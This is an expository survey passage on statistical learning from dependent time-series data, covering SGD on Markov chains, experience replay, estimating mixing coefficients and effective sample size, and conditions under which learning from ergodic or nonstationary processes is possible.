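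(1 − C/(κ t_mix))ⁿ,

where C is a constant and 1/κ is the smallest mean squared input in any direction. Independent data reduce this initial error t_mix times faster.

### The algorithm can waste information

The rates above for realizable problems belong to exact least squares, which weighs all the observations together. Large-scale learning mostly uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which processes one observation at a time:

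w ← w − αXₜ(⟨Xₜ, w⟩ − Yₜ).

Here α is the step size and ⟨Xₜ, w⟩ is the current prediction. Bresler and colleagues analyse a constant step size and average the weights over the second half of the run. This method is optimal for independent data but can fail in two ways on Markov chains.

When the model is misspecified, the average may settle on the wrong answer. In one example, the input is either 1/2 or −1, and Y is always 1/2. The chain switches between the two inputs with probability 0.05 at each step, so they are equally common in the long run and the best weight is −0.2. The long-run average weight is −0.08 with step size α = 0.1 and −0.184 with α = 0.01. With independent draws, it would be exactly −0.2.

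The update at the input −1 pulls the weight toward −1/2, and the update at 1/2 pulls it toward 1 with a quarter of the strength. When the chain stays at −1 for many steps, the weight gets close to −1/2, so later updates there change it little and the stronger pull loses much of its advantage. More data does not help, because the resulting bias depends on the step size α. A smaller α reduces the bias but makes the initial error decay more slowly.

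With independent noise, SGD settles around the right answer, but on some chains its variance is of order α t_mix σ²d/n. For example, a chain may stay on one coordinate axis for many steps before moving to another. While it is on an axis, SGD keeps adjusting that axis's weight to the latest noise. When the chain moves on, the weight keeps its last value until the chain returns. The final average therefore counts that same value many times, while exact least squares would average the noise from every step.

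SGD with data drop (SGD-DD) uses only one observation in every K, where K is about t_mix ln n, so the observations it uses are nearly independent. Although it discards most of the data, it attains the best possible rate in the misspecified case, up to logarithmic factors.

Parallel SGD splits the data among K copies of SGD instead of discarding any, then averages the copies' weights. The first copy gets observations 1, K + 1, 2K + 1 and so on, and the second gets 2, K + 2, 2K + 2 and so on. Each copy's inputs are therefore nearly independent. If the noise is independent, the averaging uses all n noise values and restores the rate σ²d/n. But each copy takes only n/K steps, so the initial error still shrinks about t_mix times more slowly than with independent data.

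| Method | Misspecified | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, constant step | can settle on a wrong answer | t_mix σ²d/n |
| SGD with data drop | t_mix σ²d/n | t_mix σ²d/n |
| Parallel SGD | t_mix σ²d/n | σ²d/n |
| Best possible | t_mix σ²d/n | σ²d/n |

The rates are for the worst-case chain after the initial error has decayed, and they omit constants, step sizes and logarithms. In the misspecified case, the rate for parallel SGD follows from the rate for data drop, because averaging the weights of several copies gives a squared loss no higher than the copies' average loss.

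A chain with more structure can allow faster progress on the initial error. Bresler and colleagues study the Gaussian series

Xₜ₊₁ = √(1 − ε²) Xₜ + εGₜ₊₁

in d dimensions, with independent normal Gₜ and a mixing time of order (ln d)/ε². When ε is small, consecutive inputs point in almost the same direction, so SGD spends many steps correcting the same part of w. Its initial error shrinks no faster than roughly exp(−nε²/d), about the same rate as with data drop.

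Experience replay, a common technique in reinforcement learning, stores a stretch of observations in a buffer and trains on random draws from it. In Bresler and colleagues' version, SGD takes as many steps as the buffer has usable observations, then moves to the next buffer after a gap. The draws mix inputs from distant parts of the buffer, so the updates cover more directions. The initial error shrinks like exp(−nε/d), up to a constant in the exponent, which is faster by a factor of 1/ε, or about √t_mix. The guaranteed variance is √t_mix σ²d/n.

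In a simulation with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, averaged over 100 runs, replay brought its initial error below its noise error after about 50,000 observations, well before the other two methods did. The theorem requires ε ≤ 0.21, buffers of at least 1/ε⁷ observations and a dimension of at least the order of the buffer size to the fourth power. Even at ε = 0.21, that means more than 55,000 observations per buffer and a dimension of around 10¹⁹. The simulation used buffers of only 1/ε² = 10,000 observations, so it supports replay in a setting that the theorem does not cover.

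### Long windows and many series

Under blocking, a long input window requires longer gaps and so leaves fewer examples. Even, Yüksel and Flammarion (2024), in *Long-Context Linear System Identification*, show that least squares need not pay this cost. They study vector series in which each value is a linear function of the last p values plus independent noise. From N separate series of length T, a least-squares estimate with a limit on the size of the coefficients has a total squared error of order

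pd²/(N(T − p)),

up to logarithmic factors, a limit on the size of the system and a constant that depends on the confidence level. The numerator is the number of coefficients, and N(T − p) is the number of examples with a complete window. A longer window adds coefficients to estimate and loses the first p values of each series, but it does not otherwise deflate the sample.

Even et al. also consider learners who use a window shorter than p. For strictly stable systems, they find that the amount of data needed depends only on the window length. A short window can still change what the learner estimates. If Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + 0.3Xₜ₋₂ + Wₜ, least squares on the last value alone converges to 0.5/(1 − 0.3), about 0.71, instead of 0.5, because the last value is correlated with the omitted one.

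Having many independent series can remove the need for mixing. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the effective sample sizes that different arguments give for m independent series of length T. Treating each whole series as one observation gives m. Cutting each series into blocks of length κ gives mT/κ, if the series mix. The paper's own method gives mT for estimating parameters by maximum likelihood. For 100 series of 1,000 values and κ = 50, the effective sample sizes are 100, 2,000 and 100,000, respectively.

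Their proof begins with the pessimistic count. It treats each series as a single observation and bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the fitted and true distributions of a whole series. For a model with p parameters, this distance is of order p/m. Close to the true parameter θ*, the squared distance is approximately

¼ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ*),

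where I is the Fisher information of one series, which measures how sharply its likelihood distinguishes nearby parameters. The information adds up over time. If it grows in proportion to T in every direction, a distance of order p/m means a squared parameter error of order p/(mT).

The condition on the information is necessary. If each of m series consists of a separate flip of the same biased coin, copied T times, increasing T adds no information about the bias, and the effective sample size stays at m. The true distribution must also belong to the model.

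Mixing is not needed when the conditions hold. Shekhtman and colleagues apply the method to mixtures of Markov chains, regression with non-Gaussian noise, a nonlinear system with sinusoidal dynamics and a simple attention model for sequences. They also describe an earlier result for linear systems that gives the full mT, even for explosive systems, once the number of series is at least on the order of the dimension. With only one series from an explosive system with several coordinates, least squares does not always converge to the true matrix.

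### A slower rate for deep Q-learning

In deep Q-learning, an agent trains a neural network to predict Q(s, a), the discounted total future reward after taking action a in state s. It draws small batches from a replay buffer, and earlier analyses usually treated those draws as independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, allow dependent draws and measure the dependence by a τ-mixing coefficient, the largest average change that knowing the past makes to the expected value of any function whose slope is at most 1. The τ here does not stand for a mixing time. τ-mixing is a weaker condition than α-mixing.

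Halgryn and colleagues' error bound has a worse exponent than the bound for independent data, and an extra penalty that depends on dimension. This loss is greater than that from reducing the effective sample size by a constant factor, because the gap between the two bounds widens as the sample grows. Halgryn and colleagues attribute the loss to a reduced effective sample size.

An upper bound of this kind does not prove that the penalty is unavoidable. Each update is a regression that uses the current state and action to predict the sum of the observed reward and the next state's predicted value. If the network that supplies the predicted values is fixed in advance, the errors have mean zero given the past, as in Ziemann and Tu's model. Their theorem would then suggest that the regression learns at the same rate as with independent data after a burn-in, but only under the theorem's stronger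 conditions on mixing and on the function class. Part of the penalty may therefore come from the weaker mixing condition or from the proof.

How the agent samples the buffer also matters. Halgryn and colleagues prove that a batch keeps the decay rate of the original series if the sampler never repeats an observation and keeps the observations in time order. Their guarantee does not cover standard deep Q-learning, which samples with replacement and so can repeat an observation within a batch. In experiments on standard control tasks, they found clear dependence in the replay buffers, while correlations within the sampled batches decayed roughly exponentially.

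## Can effective sample size be measured from one series?

The bounds so far need a mixing coefficient, a spectral gap or a long-run variance, and an analyst with a single series knows none of them. In *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, Shalizi recommends Meir's forecasting bounds but notes that they require a mixing rate "which we don't really know how to estimate". Researchers have since built several estimators, but all their errors depend on the same dependence they are meant to measure, and a series that mixes slowly enough can look independent throughout the observed data.

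### Adding up sample autocorrelations

The usual method puts sample autocorrelations into the variance formula for a mean:

ρ̂ₖ = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)².

Analysts sum the estimated autocorrelations only up to a lag beyond which the estimates look like noise. Summing over all lags fails because deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, which makes 1 + 2(ρ̂₁ + … + ρ̂ₙ₋₁) exactly zero for every series and the estimated effective sample size infinite.

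This assumes that correlations at longer lags are negligible. Suppose a sensor's readings are a level of +1 or −1 plus independent noise with variance 1, and the level switches with probability 1/100,000 at each step. There is a 90% chance that the level never switches in 10,000 readings. The readings then look like independent noise around a constant, and the truncated sum gives an n_eff of about 10,000. The true value is about 2, because the average of the readings lies near the current level rather than the long-run mean of zero.

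The method gives no finite-sample interval either. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) points out that the methods used to check Markov chain Monte Carlo runs generally have only asymptotic guarantees.

Zaytsev and colleagues replace the truncated sum with the n_eff from their fitted Gaussian-process model. In 300 simulated trials with 48 observations each, this raised the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for risk from 77% to 94%. On real monitoring data, coverage rose from 90% to 94% for fine-particle pollution and from 74% to 88% for ozone. A cruder correction, based only on the autocorrelation of the inputs, covered the ozone risk 98% of the time with intervals almost twice as wide. Both corrections are approximations that depend on accurate fitted correlations.

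### Estimating β with histograms

McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, built the first estimator of β(k) from a single path. They divide the range of the data into cells and record how often a block of d consecutive values falls into each combination of cells. They do the same for pairs of blocks k steps apart. The estimate is half the total difference between the frequencies of the pairs and the frequencies that independence would imply:

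β̂(k) = ½ Σ |f(u, v) − f(u) f(v)|, summed over all combinations u and v.

The method assumes a stationary, β-mixing process and, for continuous data, a smooth density. Short blocks miss any dependence that appears only in longer ones, so the coefficient for blocks of length d is at most β(k) and approaches it as d grows. McDonald and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to β(k) if d grows slowly while the cells shrink. They give no general convergence rate because nobody knows how fast the finite-block coefficients approach β(k). Even for a fixed d, their bound on the estimation error depends on the true mixing coefficients, which are unknown, so an analyst cannot use it to compute a confidence interval.

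For Markov processes of known order, they do state a rate, close to 1/√n. This is reasonable for data with finitely many possible values, but for continuous data their proof leaves out the expected error of the histograms. With the best cell width, their lemma on histograms guarantees only an error of order n^(−1/4) for a first-order process, up to logarithmic factors. They simulated an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.5, using up to a million values, and concluded that accurate estimation is difficult even with that much data.

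The estimate is also biased upward at long lags. It cannot be negative, so when the true coefficient is close to zero, sampling noise pushes the estimate up. McDonald and colleagues simulated 1,000 values of a two-state chain with β(k) = (4/9)/2ᵏ and got good estimates up to about lag 5. At lag 10 the true coefficient is 0.0004, but noise alone produces an average estimate of about 0.014.

Blocking requires a much more precise estimate of β than this. An analyst who keeps only spaced-out points from that chain, and allows the coupling a 0.01 probability of failure, needs a spacing of 12 and has to know that β(12) is below 0.00012. In general, blocking requires β(k) to be of order k/n, while an estimate from n values has an error of at least about 1/√n. The analyst therefore has to fit a curve to the estimates at short lags and extrapolate, so the decay rate at the lags used for blocking remains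 an assumption.

High dimension is another problem with real data. McDonald and colleagues applied the method to 19,288 daily recession indicators for six countries. With blocks of 20 days, the histogram for pairs of blocks has 2²⁴⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty.

### The mixing time of a Markov chain

For a Markov chain with d states, Hsu and colleagues obtained a finite-sample interval that requires no knowledge of the chain's parameters. They assume that the chain is reversible, so that in the long run it moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i. They estimate its absolute spectral gap γ, which determines the mixing time up to a logarithmic factor:

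(1/γ − 1) ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ) ln(4/π_min),

where π_min is the long-run probability of the rarest state.

No method can measure effective sample size from one series before the path has visited the relevant states. Hsu and colleagues compare two chains that both move from state 1 to state 2 with probability p. In one chain, every step is an independent draw. In the other, state 2 repeats itself half the time. With p = 0.001, a path of 250 steps that starts in state 1 has a 78% chance of never reaching state 2, and no method can tell from such a path whether the gap γ is 1 or about ½. They also prove that for some chains with d roughly equally likely states, estimating the gap requires a path of order (d ln d)/γ steps.

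Their 2015 estimator needs a path of order 1/(π_min γ³), up to logarithmic factors. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in an extended version with the same title, reduced this to 1/(π_min γ), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the states are about equally likely. With ten equally likely states and a gap γ of 0.01, the required path length falls from ten million steps to a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

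The improvement comes from skipping observations. The original estimator's additive error is about the same whether the gap is large or small, so its relative error is large when the gap is small. Keeping only every a-th observation gives a chain with a much larger gap, 1 − (1 − γ)ᵃ instead of γ. Hsu and colleagues double a until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, then convert the result back to the original time scale.

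These path lengths depend on the unknown γ and π_min, so an analyst can't use them to check whether a particular path is long enough. The computable interval avoids this problem by starting from the transition probabilities. The error in the estimated probability of moving from i to j depends on the number of visits to state i, which the analyst can count, and not on the mixing time. The procedure first bounds these errors, then calculates the stationary distribution and the gap from the estimated probabilities and bounds how far the errors could have shifted both.

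However, the 2015 procedure gives a wide interval for the spectral gap. The table shows the results for a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and has a true gap of 0.1, assuming that the observed frequencies equal their expected values. The certified n_eff comes from putting the lower end of the interval into the spectral-gap form of Hoeffding's inequality.

| n | 95% interval for the gap | Certified n_eff | True n_eff |
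|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.59 | none | 526 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 to 0.184 | 820 | 5,260 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.079 to 0.121 | 41,000 | 52,600 |

With 10,000 values, the interval includes a gap of zero, so it puts no upper limit on the mixing time. An analyst who knew that the two states were symmetric could count the switches and, with the same number of values, place the gap between about 0.091 and 0.109.

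The interval also widens quickly as the number of states grows or the rarest state becomes less likely. For chains that are not reversible, Hsu and colleagues say that the corresponding approach would give a width of order n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the length of the series and d is the number of states. With ten states, halving that width would take about a million times as much data. Their lower bounds also rule out such intervals for large or continuous state spaces unless the analyst assumes further structure.

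### Without the Markov assumption

Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, assume only that the process is stationary and ergodic. Their estimators use a single path and converge to the sum of the α coefficients and the sum of the β coefficients over all lags. They left estimating the φ coefficients as an open problem, because φ can depend on extremely rare pasts.

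*Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) gives a strongly consistent estimator of this sum from one series. The estimator divides the data range into ever finer cells and compares how often a future pattern occurs after a given past pattern with how often it occurs overall. For each lag, it takes the largest difference, ignoring past patterns rarer than a cutoff, and then adds these differences across lags. The cutoff falls toward zero as the series grows, so every past pattern with positive probability is eventually included. If the true sum is infinite, the estimate grows without limit.

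Knowing the φ sum would be useful because it bounds the norm in Kontorovich and Ramanan's inequality. But Yao's theorem gives no rate of convergence and no interval, and no procedure can give a finite interval that is valid for every stationary ergodic process.

Suppose a machine records independent fair flips but, about once in a billion steps, starts copying a single flip for a million steps on average. The chance that 1,000 recorded values include any copying is about 0.001, yet the φ sum is about a million. After a long run of equal values, the machine is still copying m steps later, and so produces another long run, with probability about e^(−m/1,000,000). At a random time, the probability of such a run is only about 0.001. A valid 95% interval for the φ sum must contain the true value at least 95% of the time when the data come from this machine. Because the machine's recorded values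 are almost always indistinguishable from ordinary fair flips, the interval's upper limit must also reach about a million almost 95% of the time for fair flips, whose φ sum is zero. Making the copied runs longer and rarer raises the required limit without bound.

### A radius that is valid eventually

Alquier and Doukhan (2026), in *Empirical concentration for chains with infinite memory*, settle for a weaker guarantee. Anyone can compute their confidence radius from the data, but it is valid only beyond an unknown sample size. Their processes may depend on the entire past. Let dⱼ be the largest change in the next value's distribution that results from changing only the value j steps back, and let

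θ = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …),

which they assume is positive. For data with finitely many possible values, and a predictor h fixed in advance with losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ (1/θ) √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The effective sample size is therefore θ²n. The sticky coin with s = 0.9 has d₁ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, so 10,000 values count as 100, as in the coupling bound for single observations.

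Estimating θ starts with counting how often each value follows each combination of the last K values. The estimate of dⱼ is the largest difference in these frequencies between two combinations that differ only in position j. The user then chooses κ between 0 and 1, divides the estimated θ by a safety factor of 1 + κ, and puts the result into the formula for the radius. The theory requires every value to have at least some minimum probability after every past, and the influence of old values to fade fast enough, but the user does not have to know the minimum or how fast the influence fades.

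For any chosen q, the computed radius holds with probability at least 1 − δ − n^(−q) once n exceeds a threshold N. As n grows, the radius approaches (1 + κ) times what it would be if θ were known. But N depends on the unknown process, and Alquier and Doukhan state that the theorem guarantees no finite radius when n is below N.

The threshold can be enormous. Their default K is almost exactly the whole-number part of √(ln n), which is 3 for n between about 8,100 and 8.9 million. A delayed sticky coin, for example, copies the value from ten steps earlier with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a fresh flip. Its last three values carry no information about the next one, so the estimated θ is close to 1, while the true θ is 0.1. With a million values and κ = 0.1, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean about half the time. The default K does not reach 10, which is needed to detect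 this dependence, until n is about 10⁴³.

This dependence would be easy to see in a plot of the autocorrelations, and the theorem allows other choices of K as long as K grows more slowly than ln n. The example is therefore a reason only to avoid relying on the default K, rather than to reject the whole method.

For continuous data in a bounded cube, Alquier and Doukhan estimate the conditional density and its derivatives instead of counting combinations. This requires smooth densities that stay above some positive minimum, and the estimate of θ converges more slowly. For unbounded data, they write, "all our tools collapse". They also describe a 2026 result by Jerison that needs no estimate of a dependence coefficient. It applies to Markov chains that occasionally restart, which divides the path into independent cycles. The result's leading terms can be computed from the data, but its smaller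 terms contain unknown quantities.

### An experiment at matched effective sample size

In a simulation, the dependence is known, so an experimenter can hold the effective sample size fixed and vary the dependence. Gahtan and Bronstein did this with 288 temporal convolutional networks trained to predict the next value of an AR(1) series. They used four coefficients ρ from 0.2 to 0.8, six effective sample sizes from 500 to 16,000, four network depths and three random seeds. They used the variance-based formula for a mean to set the length of each series. They tested each network on the last 20% of its series and measured the gap as the test mean squared error minus the training mean squared error.

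At an effective sample size of 2,000, the average gap was 0.018 (standard deviation 0.036) for ρ = 0.8 and 0.074 (0.081) for ρ = 0.2. Gahtan and Bronstein conclude that stronger dependence can improve generalization when the amount of information is fixed. They add that comparing series of equal length can reverse the ranking, because at 4,096 values the weakly dependent series has an n_eff of about 2,731 and the strongly dependent one has about 455.

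The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper reports. With 12 runs in each group, it gives p < 0.001 and an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 1.5, but its means and standard deviations give a Welch t statistic of 2.19, a p-value of about 0.045 and an effect size of 0.89. The discrepancy may come from using the smaller standard deviation, 0.036, for both groups, which would give roughly the published figures. The comparison is also one of 36 that the grid allows between two coefficients at the same effective sample size, so a p-value of 0.045 is not strong evidence.

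A larger problem is that the series had 18,000 values for ρ = 0.8 and only 3,000 for ρ = 0.2. The matching formula equalizes the accuracy of an estimated mean, but the networks learned one-step prediction, where each error is new noise independent of the past and the effective sample size is close to the full n. In least-squares regression with p coefficients and noise variance σ², the expected gap between test and training error is about 2pσ²/n. If the networks behave similarly, six times as much data should reduce a gap of 0.074 to about 0.012. The observed gap of 0.018 is larger than that, so the difference in length is enough to explain the result without any benefit from dependence.

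The rates at which the gaps shrink support this reading. Gahtan and Bronstein fitted rates of n_eff^(−1.21) for ρ = 0.2 and n_eff^(−0.89) for ρ = 0.8. For a fixed ρ, n_eff is proportional to n, so both rates are close to 1/n. If the fitted curves pass through the gaps reported at n_eff = 2,000, they imply gaps of about 0.05 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.07 for ρ = 0.8 at an equal length of 4,096. This reverses the ranking at n_eff = 2,000, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

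The two series also have different block counts under Gahtan and Bronstein's own theorem. With an input window of 32 values, the count is about 230 for ρ = 0.8 and 78 for ρ = 0.2.

Gahtan and Bronstein used the test loss to decide when to stop training, so the test set helped select the network and its loss is a biased estimate of risk. This selection lowers the measured gap, possibly by different amounts for test sets of 600 and 3,600 values. The shorter series also give noisier measurements. The noise in the simulated data has variance 0.25, so even a perfect predictor would have a gap with a standard deviation across series of about 0.017 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.007 for ρ = 0.8.

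A better test of whether dependence helps would compare series of equal length, choose the stopping point on a separate validation segment and use many more independent series. Even the original matching is hard to do outside simulations. Gahtan and Bronstein also trained networks on electrocardiograms, but they did not know how dependent those recordings were, so they could report the results only by raw length.

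## What must hold for learning from a series to be possible at all?

If the rate of dependence is unknown, a learner has no numerical guarantee for a given n, but it may still succeed eventually. Whether it succeeds depends on the process, what the learner is trying to estimate, and whether it keeps receiving feedback.

### Ergodic series: convergence without a rate

Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, take a countable class of sets with finite VC dimension. For every stationary ergodic process, they prove that with probability 1

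sup over C in the class of |share of the first n observations in C − P(C)| → 0.

In classification, C can be the set of examples that a predictor gets wrong. The theorem then implies that the predictor with the lowest training error eventually has a population risk close to the lowest in its class.

Earlier results required mixing. As Adams and Nobel recount, Yu's bounds imply this convergence when β(k) falls like k⁻ʳ for some r > 0, Peškir and Yukich extended it to β(k) = (log k)⁻², and Nobel and Dembo extended it to every β-mixing process. Ergodicity is a weaker condition, because events k steps apart need to become independent only on average over k. The alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1 is therefore ergodic, although its β(k) never falls below 1/2.

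Adams and Nobel do not assume mixing, so they cannot replace blocks with independent copies. They instead suppose that uniform convergence fails and show that, for every number L, the class contains L sets that overlap in all 2ᴸ possible ways. The class would then have infinite VC dimension, which contradicts the assumption that its VC dimension is finite. The proof uses only the convergence of each individual set's frequency, which follows from the ergodic theorem.

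The class must be countable, or a countable subclass must approximate it well. Suppose a point moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, from a uniformly random start. Let the class contain, for each point on the circle, the set of all positions the motion reaches from that point, forwards or backwards. Two such sets are either identical or disjoint, so the VC dimension is 1. But one of these sets contains the entire observed path and has probability zero, so the gap between its observed frequency and its probability is 1 for every n. Ordinary classes such as half-planes don't cause this problem.

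The theorem gives no rate, and so no effective sample size, and this is unavoidable even for a single predictor. The sticky coin is ergodic for every s below 1. At s = 1 − 10⁻⁹, it switches about once in two billion steps, so a million values are all equal with probability 99.95%, in which case their average differs from one half by 0.5. However long the series is, an s close enough to 1 has the same effect.

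### Mixtures of processes

If a coin's bias p is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coin is then flipped forever, the resulting series is stationary. It is not ergodic, because its long-run average is p rather than the population mean of 1/2.

Each flip has variance 1/4, and any two flips have covariance Var(p) = 1/12. Their correlation is therefore 1/3 however far apart they are, and the variance formula gives

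n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)/3] = 3n/(n + 2).

The effective sample size for the population mean never exceeds 3. The mixing coefficients are no better, since Shalizi and Kontorovich show that β(k) = 1 at every lag for any continuous mixture of β-mixing processes. This happens because an infinite past determines p exactly, and the future must have the same p, even though each exact value had probability zero beforehand.

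Yet the bias p of the coin in hand is easy to learn. Once p is fixed, the flips are independent, so 1,000 of them are enough to estimate p to within 0.043 with 95% confidence.

Shalizi and Kontorovich extend this to mixtures in general. Suppose n observations are enough to keep the largest generalization gap below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every process in some collection. Then n observations are also enough for any mixture of those processes, if the target is the risk under the component that produced the path. The proof is that the mixture's failure probability is an average over its components, so it is at most δ if each component's is. The theorem applies only when a single n is enough for all the components, so it gives no rate when they have no rate in common.

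They contrast this with a result by Vladimir Pestov, who used conditional risk as the target for mixtures of i.i.d. processes. If s(ε, δ) independent observations give accuracy ε with confidence 1 − δ, his bound requires s(ε/2, δε). For one predictor and ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives s(ε, δ) = 738 and s(ε/2, δε) ≈ 5,350. For the coin, this increase comes from the bound, not the target. After h heads in n flips, the conditional probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which differs from the observed share h/n by at most 1/(n + 2).

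Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi (2007) note in *Nonparametric inference for ergodic, stationary time series* that, with probability 1, a path of a stationary process behaves like a path of a single ergodic process, so their analysis also covers the non-ergodic case. The same reasoning extends Adams and Nobel's theorem to all stationary processes, where the limit is the risk under the ergodic component that generated the path.

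Ergodicity therefore matters little for continuing to forecast the same series, but a great deal for using the predictor on other series from the same source. For learning about coins in general, endless flips of one coin are worth at most three observations, and flips of m coins are worth at most 3m.

### What an ergodic series does not reveal

Adams and Nobel's theorem applies to a class of functions fixed in advance. To approximate an arbitrary function, a learner has to enlarge the class as data accumulate, but slowly enough to keep the generalization gap small. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it is unclear how slowly the class must grow.

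In *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes* (1999), Nobel proved that no procedure consistently estimates the regression function E[Y | X = x] from every stationary ergodic series of pairs (X, Y), even if X and Y both lie between 0 and 1. He also proved that no procedure produces consistent classification rules for all such series with binary labels.

A similar limit applies to forecasting, where the target is the probability of the next value given the observed past. Morvai and Weiss (2007), in *Intermittent estimation of stationary time series*, report Bailey and Ryabko's proof that no estimator required to give an estimate at every time has an error that tends to zero for every ergodic binary series. The same is true for first-order Markov chains with values between 0 and 1.

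A small example shows how an estimator can keep failing. A machine has a fixed, infinite list of As and Bs. At each step, with probability 1/2, it prints an R and returns to the start of the list. Otherwise it prints the next letter on the list. If the list begins A, B, B, the output might be R A B R R A R A B B R.

A forecaster who doesn't know the list soon learns its first few letters. But whenever the current run since the last R is as long as any run so far, the next letter on the list has not yet appeared. The probability that the machine prints an A next is then either 1/2 or 0, and the forecaster can't tell which from the past. Any estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. Longer runs keep occurring, so for almost every list the forecaster makes an error of at least 1/4 infinitely often.

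The failure occurs because the forecaster must be right at every time, including the first time a new situation occurs. Only about 40 such times are expected in a million steps. Slow mixing is not the cause, since a restart erases the influence of everything before it, so β(k) is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

Several weaker goals remain within reach:

- Morvai and Weiss let the forecaster choose when to give an estimate, using only the data so far. Their error tends to zero along the chosen times. With the machine above, the forecaster could stay silent whenever the current run ties or breaks the record.
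- If the series is a binary Markov chain of finite but unknown order, a forecaster can estimate the order and then count how often each value follows each recent pattern. This works at every time.
- The forecaster can aim for a small average error over time. A few dozen large errors in a million steps hardly affect the average.
- The target can stay fixed while the data extend further into the past. Morvai and colleagues credit Ornstein with the first such estimator, for series with finitely many values, and Algoet with an extension to much more general values. Both estimate the distribution of one value given the entire infinite past.

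Because the series is stationary, the last approach also gives forecasts, and the forecast at any single late time is accurate with high probability. Bailey and Ryabko's result rules out only the stronger guarantee that every forecast is accurate from some time on.

### Learning without stationarity

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, drops stationarity and asks which processes allow learning at all. The inputs X₁, X₂, … can follow any process. The labels are noiseless, Yₜ = f*(Xₜ), and f* can be any measurable function, which in practice means any function whatever. The loss is bounded. Hanneke considers three kinds of learner:

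- An *inductive* learner sees n labelled examples and then fixes its predictor for good.
- A *self-adaptive* learner sees the same n labelled examples but can update its predictor as later inputs arrive, without seeing their labels.
- An *online* learner sees the correct label after each prediction and can update every time.

For the first two, the long-run average loss on the inputs after the first n must tend to zero as n grows. For an online learner, the average loss over the first n predictions must tend to zero. A process allows learning in a given setting if some learner achieves this with probability 1 for every f*. The learner's design may depend on the process but not on f*.

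The condition for inductive learning concerns sets that shrink to nothing. Let μ̂(A) be the long-run share of time that the path spends in A, or the upper limit of this share if it never settles. For all sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … with no point common to all of them, the condition requires

E[μ̂(Aₖ)] → 0 as k → ∞.

Hanneke proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for both inductive and self-adaptive learning. Equivalently, for every division of the input space into countably many cells, the long-run share of time the series spends in cells that the first n inputs missed must tend to zero as n grows.

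The second version shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose each cell is labeled 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. A learner that has never seen a label from a cell can only guess there, and is wrong half the time on average. If the path keeps spending a fixed share of its time in new cells, the loss cannot go to zero.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, Hanneke shows that a single countable list of functions can approximate every measurable function on every process that meets the condition. The learner searches a growing part of this list for a function that fits the data. It scores each function by its highest average loss over a range of initial stretches of the data, rather than by its average loss over the whole sample, because long-run frequencies might not converge.

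All stationary processes meet the condition, and so do many nonstationary ones. In one of Hanneke's examples, the process alternates between two values in blocks, each three times as long as the one before. The share of time spent at each value keeps rising to at least 2/3 and falling to at most 1/3, but a learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the label for each value.

Online learning needs a weaker condition. For every division of the input space into countably many cells, the number of cells that the first T inputs visit must be o(T), a vanishing fraction of T. Hanneke proved this condition necessary by using the same random labels, since an online learner can only guess on its first visit to each cell. He proved it sufficient when the input space is countable or the process is deterministic, and offered $1,000 for an answer to whether it is sufficient in general.

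### Working through some processes

The simplest unlearnable process is Xₜ = t, where the only input is the time. Each input is new, so if every whole number is its own cell, the first T inputs visit T cells. The labels can be any sequence, so past labels don't help predict the next one, and none of the three kinds of learner can succeed.

Now let Xₜ = ⌊log₂ t⌋, the whole-number part of log₂ t. The series takes the value 0 once, 1 twice, 2 four times, 3 eight times and so on. In a million steps it takes only 20 different values, so an online learner that memorizes labels makes at most 20 mistakes.

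An inductive learner with 1,000 labelled examples has seen the values 0 to 9. Of the first million inputs, 99.9% have values of 10 or more, and this share tends to 100% as more inputs arrive. A self-adaptive learner also fails, because it receives the new values without their labels. The condition is violated because the sets Aₖ = {k, k + 1, …} shrink to the empty set, but the path eventually enters each of them and stays there, so μ̂(Aₖ) = 1 for every k.

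Some random walks meet the online condition and others don't. A walk that moves up or down by 1 at each step visits only about 1,600 different whole numbers in a million steps, so an online learner can memorize them. The other two kinds of learner fail because the walk spends almost all its time outside any fixed finite set. All three fail on a random walk with normally distributed steps, because the cells can shrink fast enough with distance from zero that almost every step lands in a new one.

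| Process | Cells visited in T steps | Inductive or self-adaptive | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stationary process | o(T) | yes | yes |
| Two values, blocks tripling in length | at most 2 | yes | yes |
| ⌊log₂ t⌋ | about log₂ T | no | yes |
| Random walk, steps of ±1 | about √T, up to a constant | no | yes |
| Random walk, normal steps | about T for some divisions | no | no |
| t | T | no | no |

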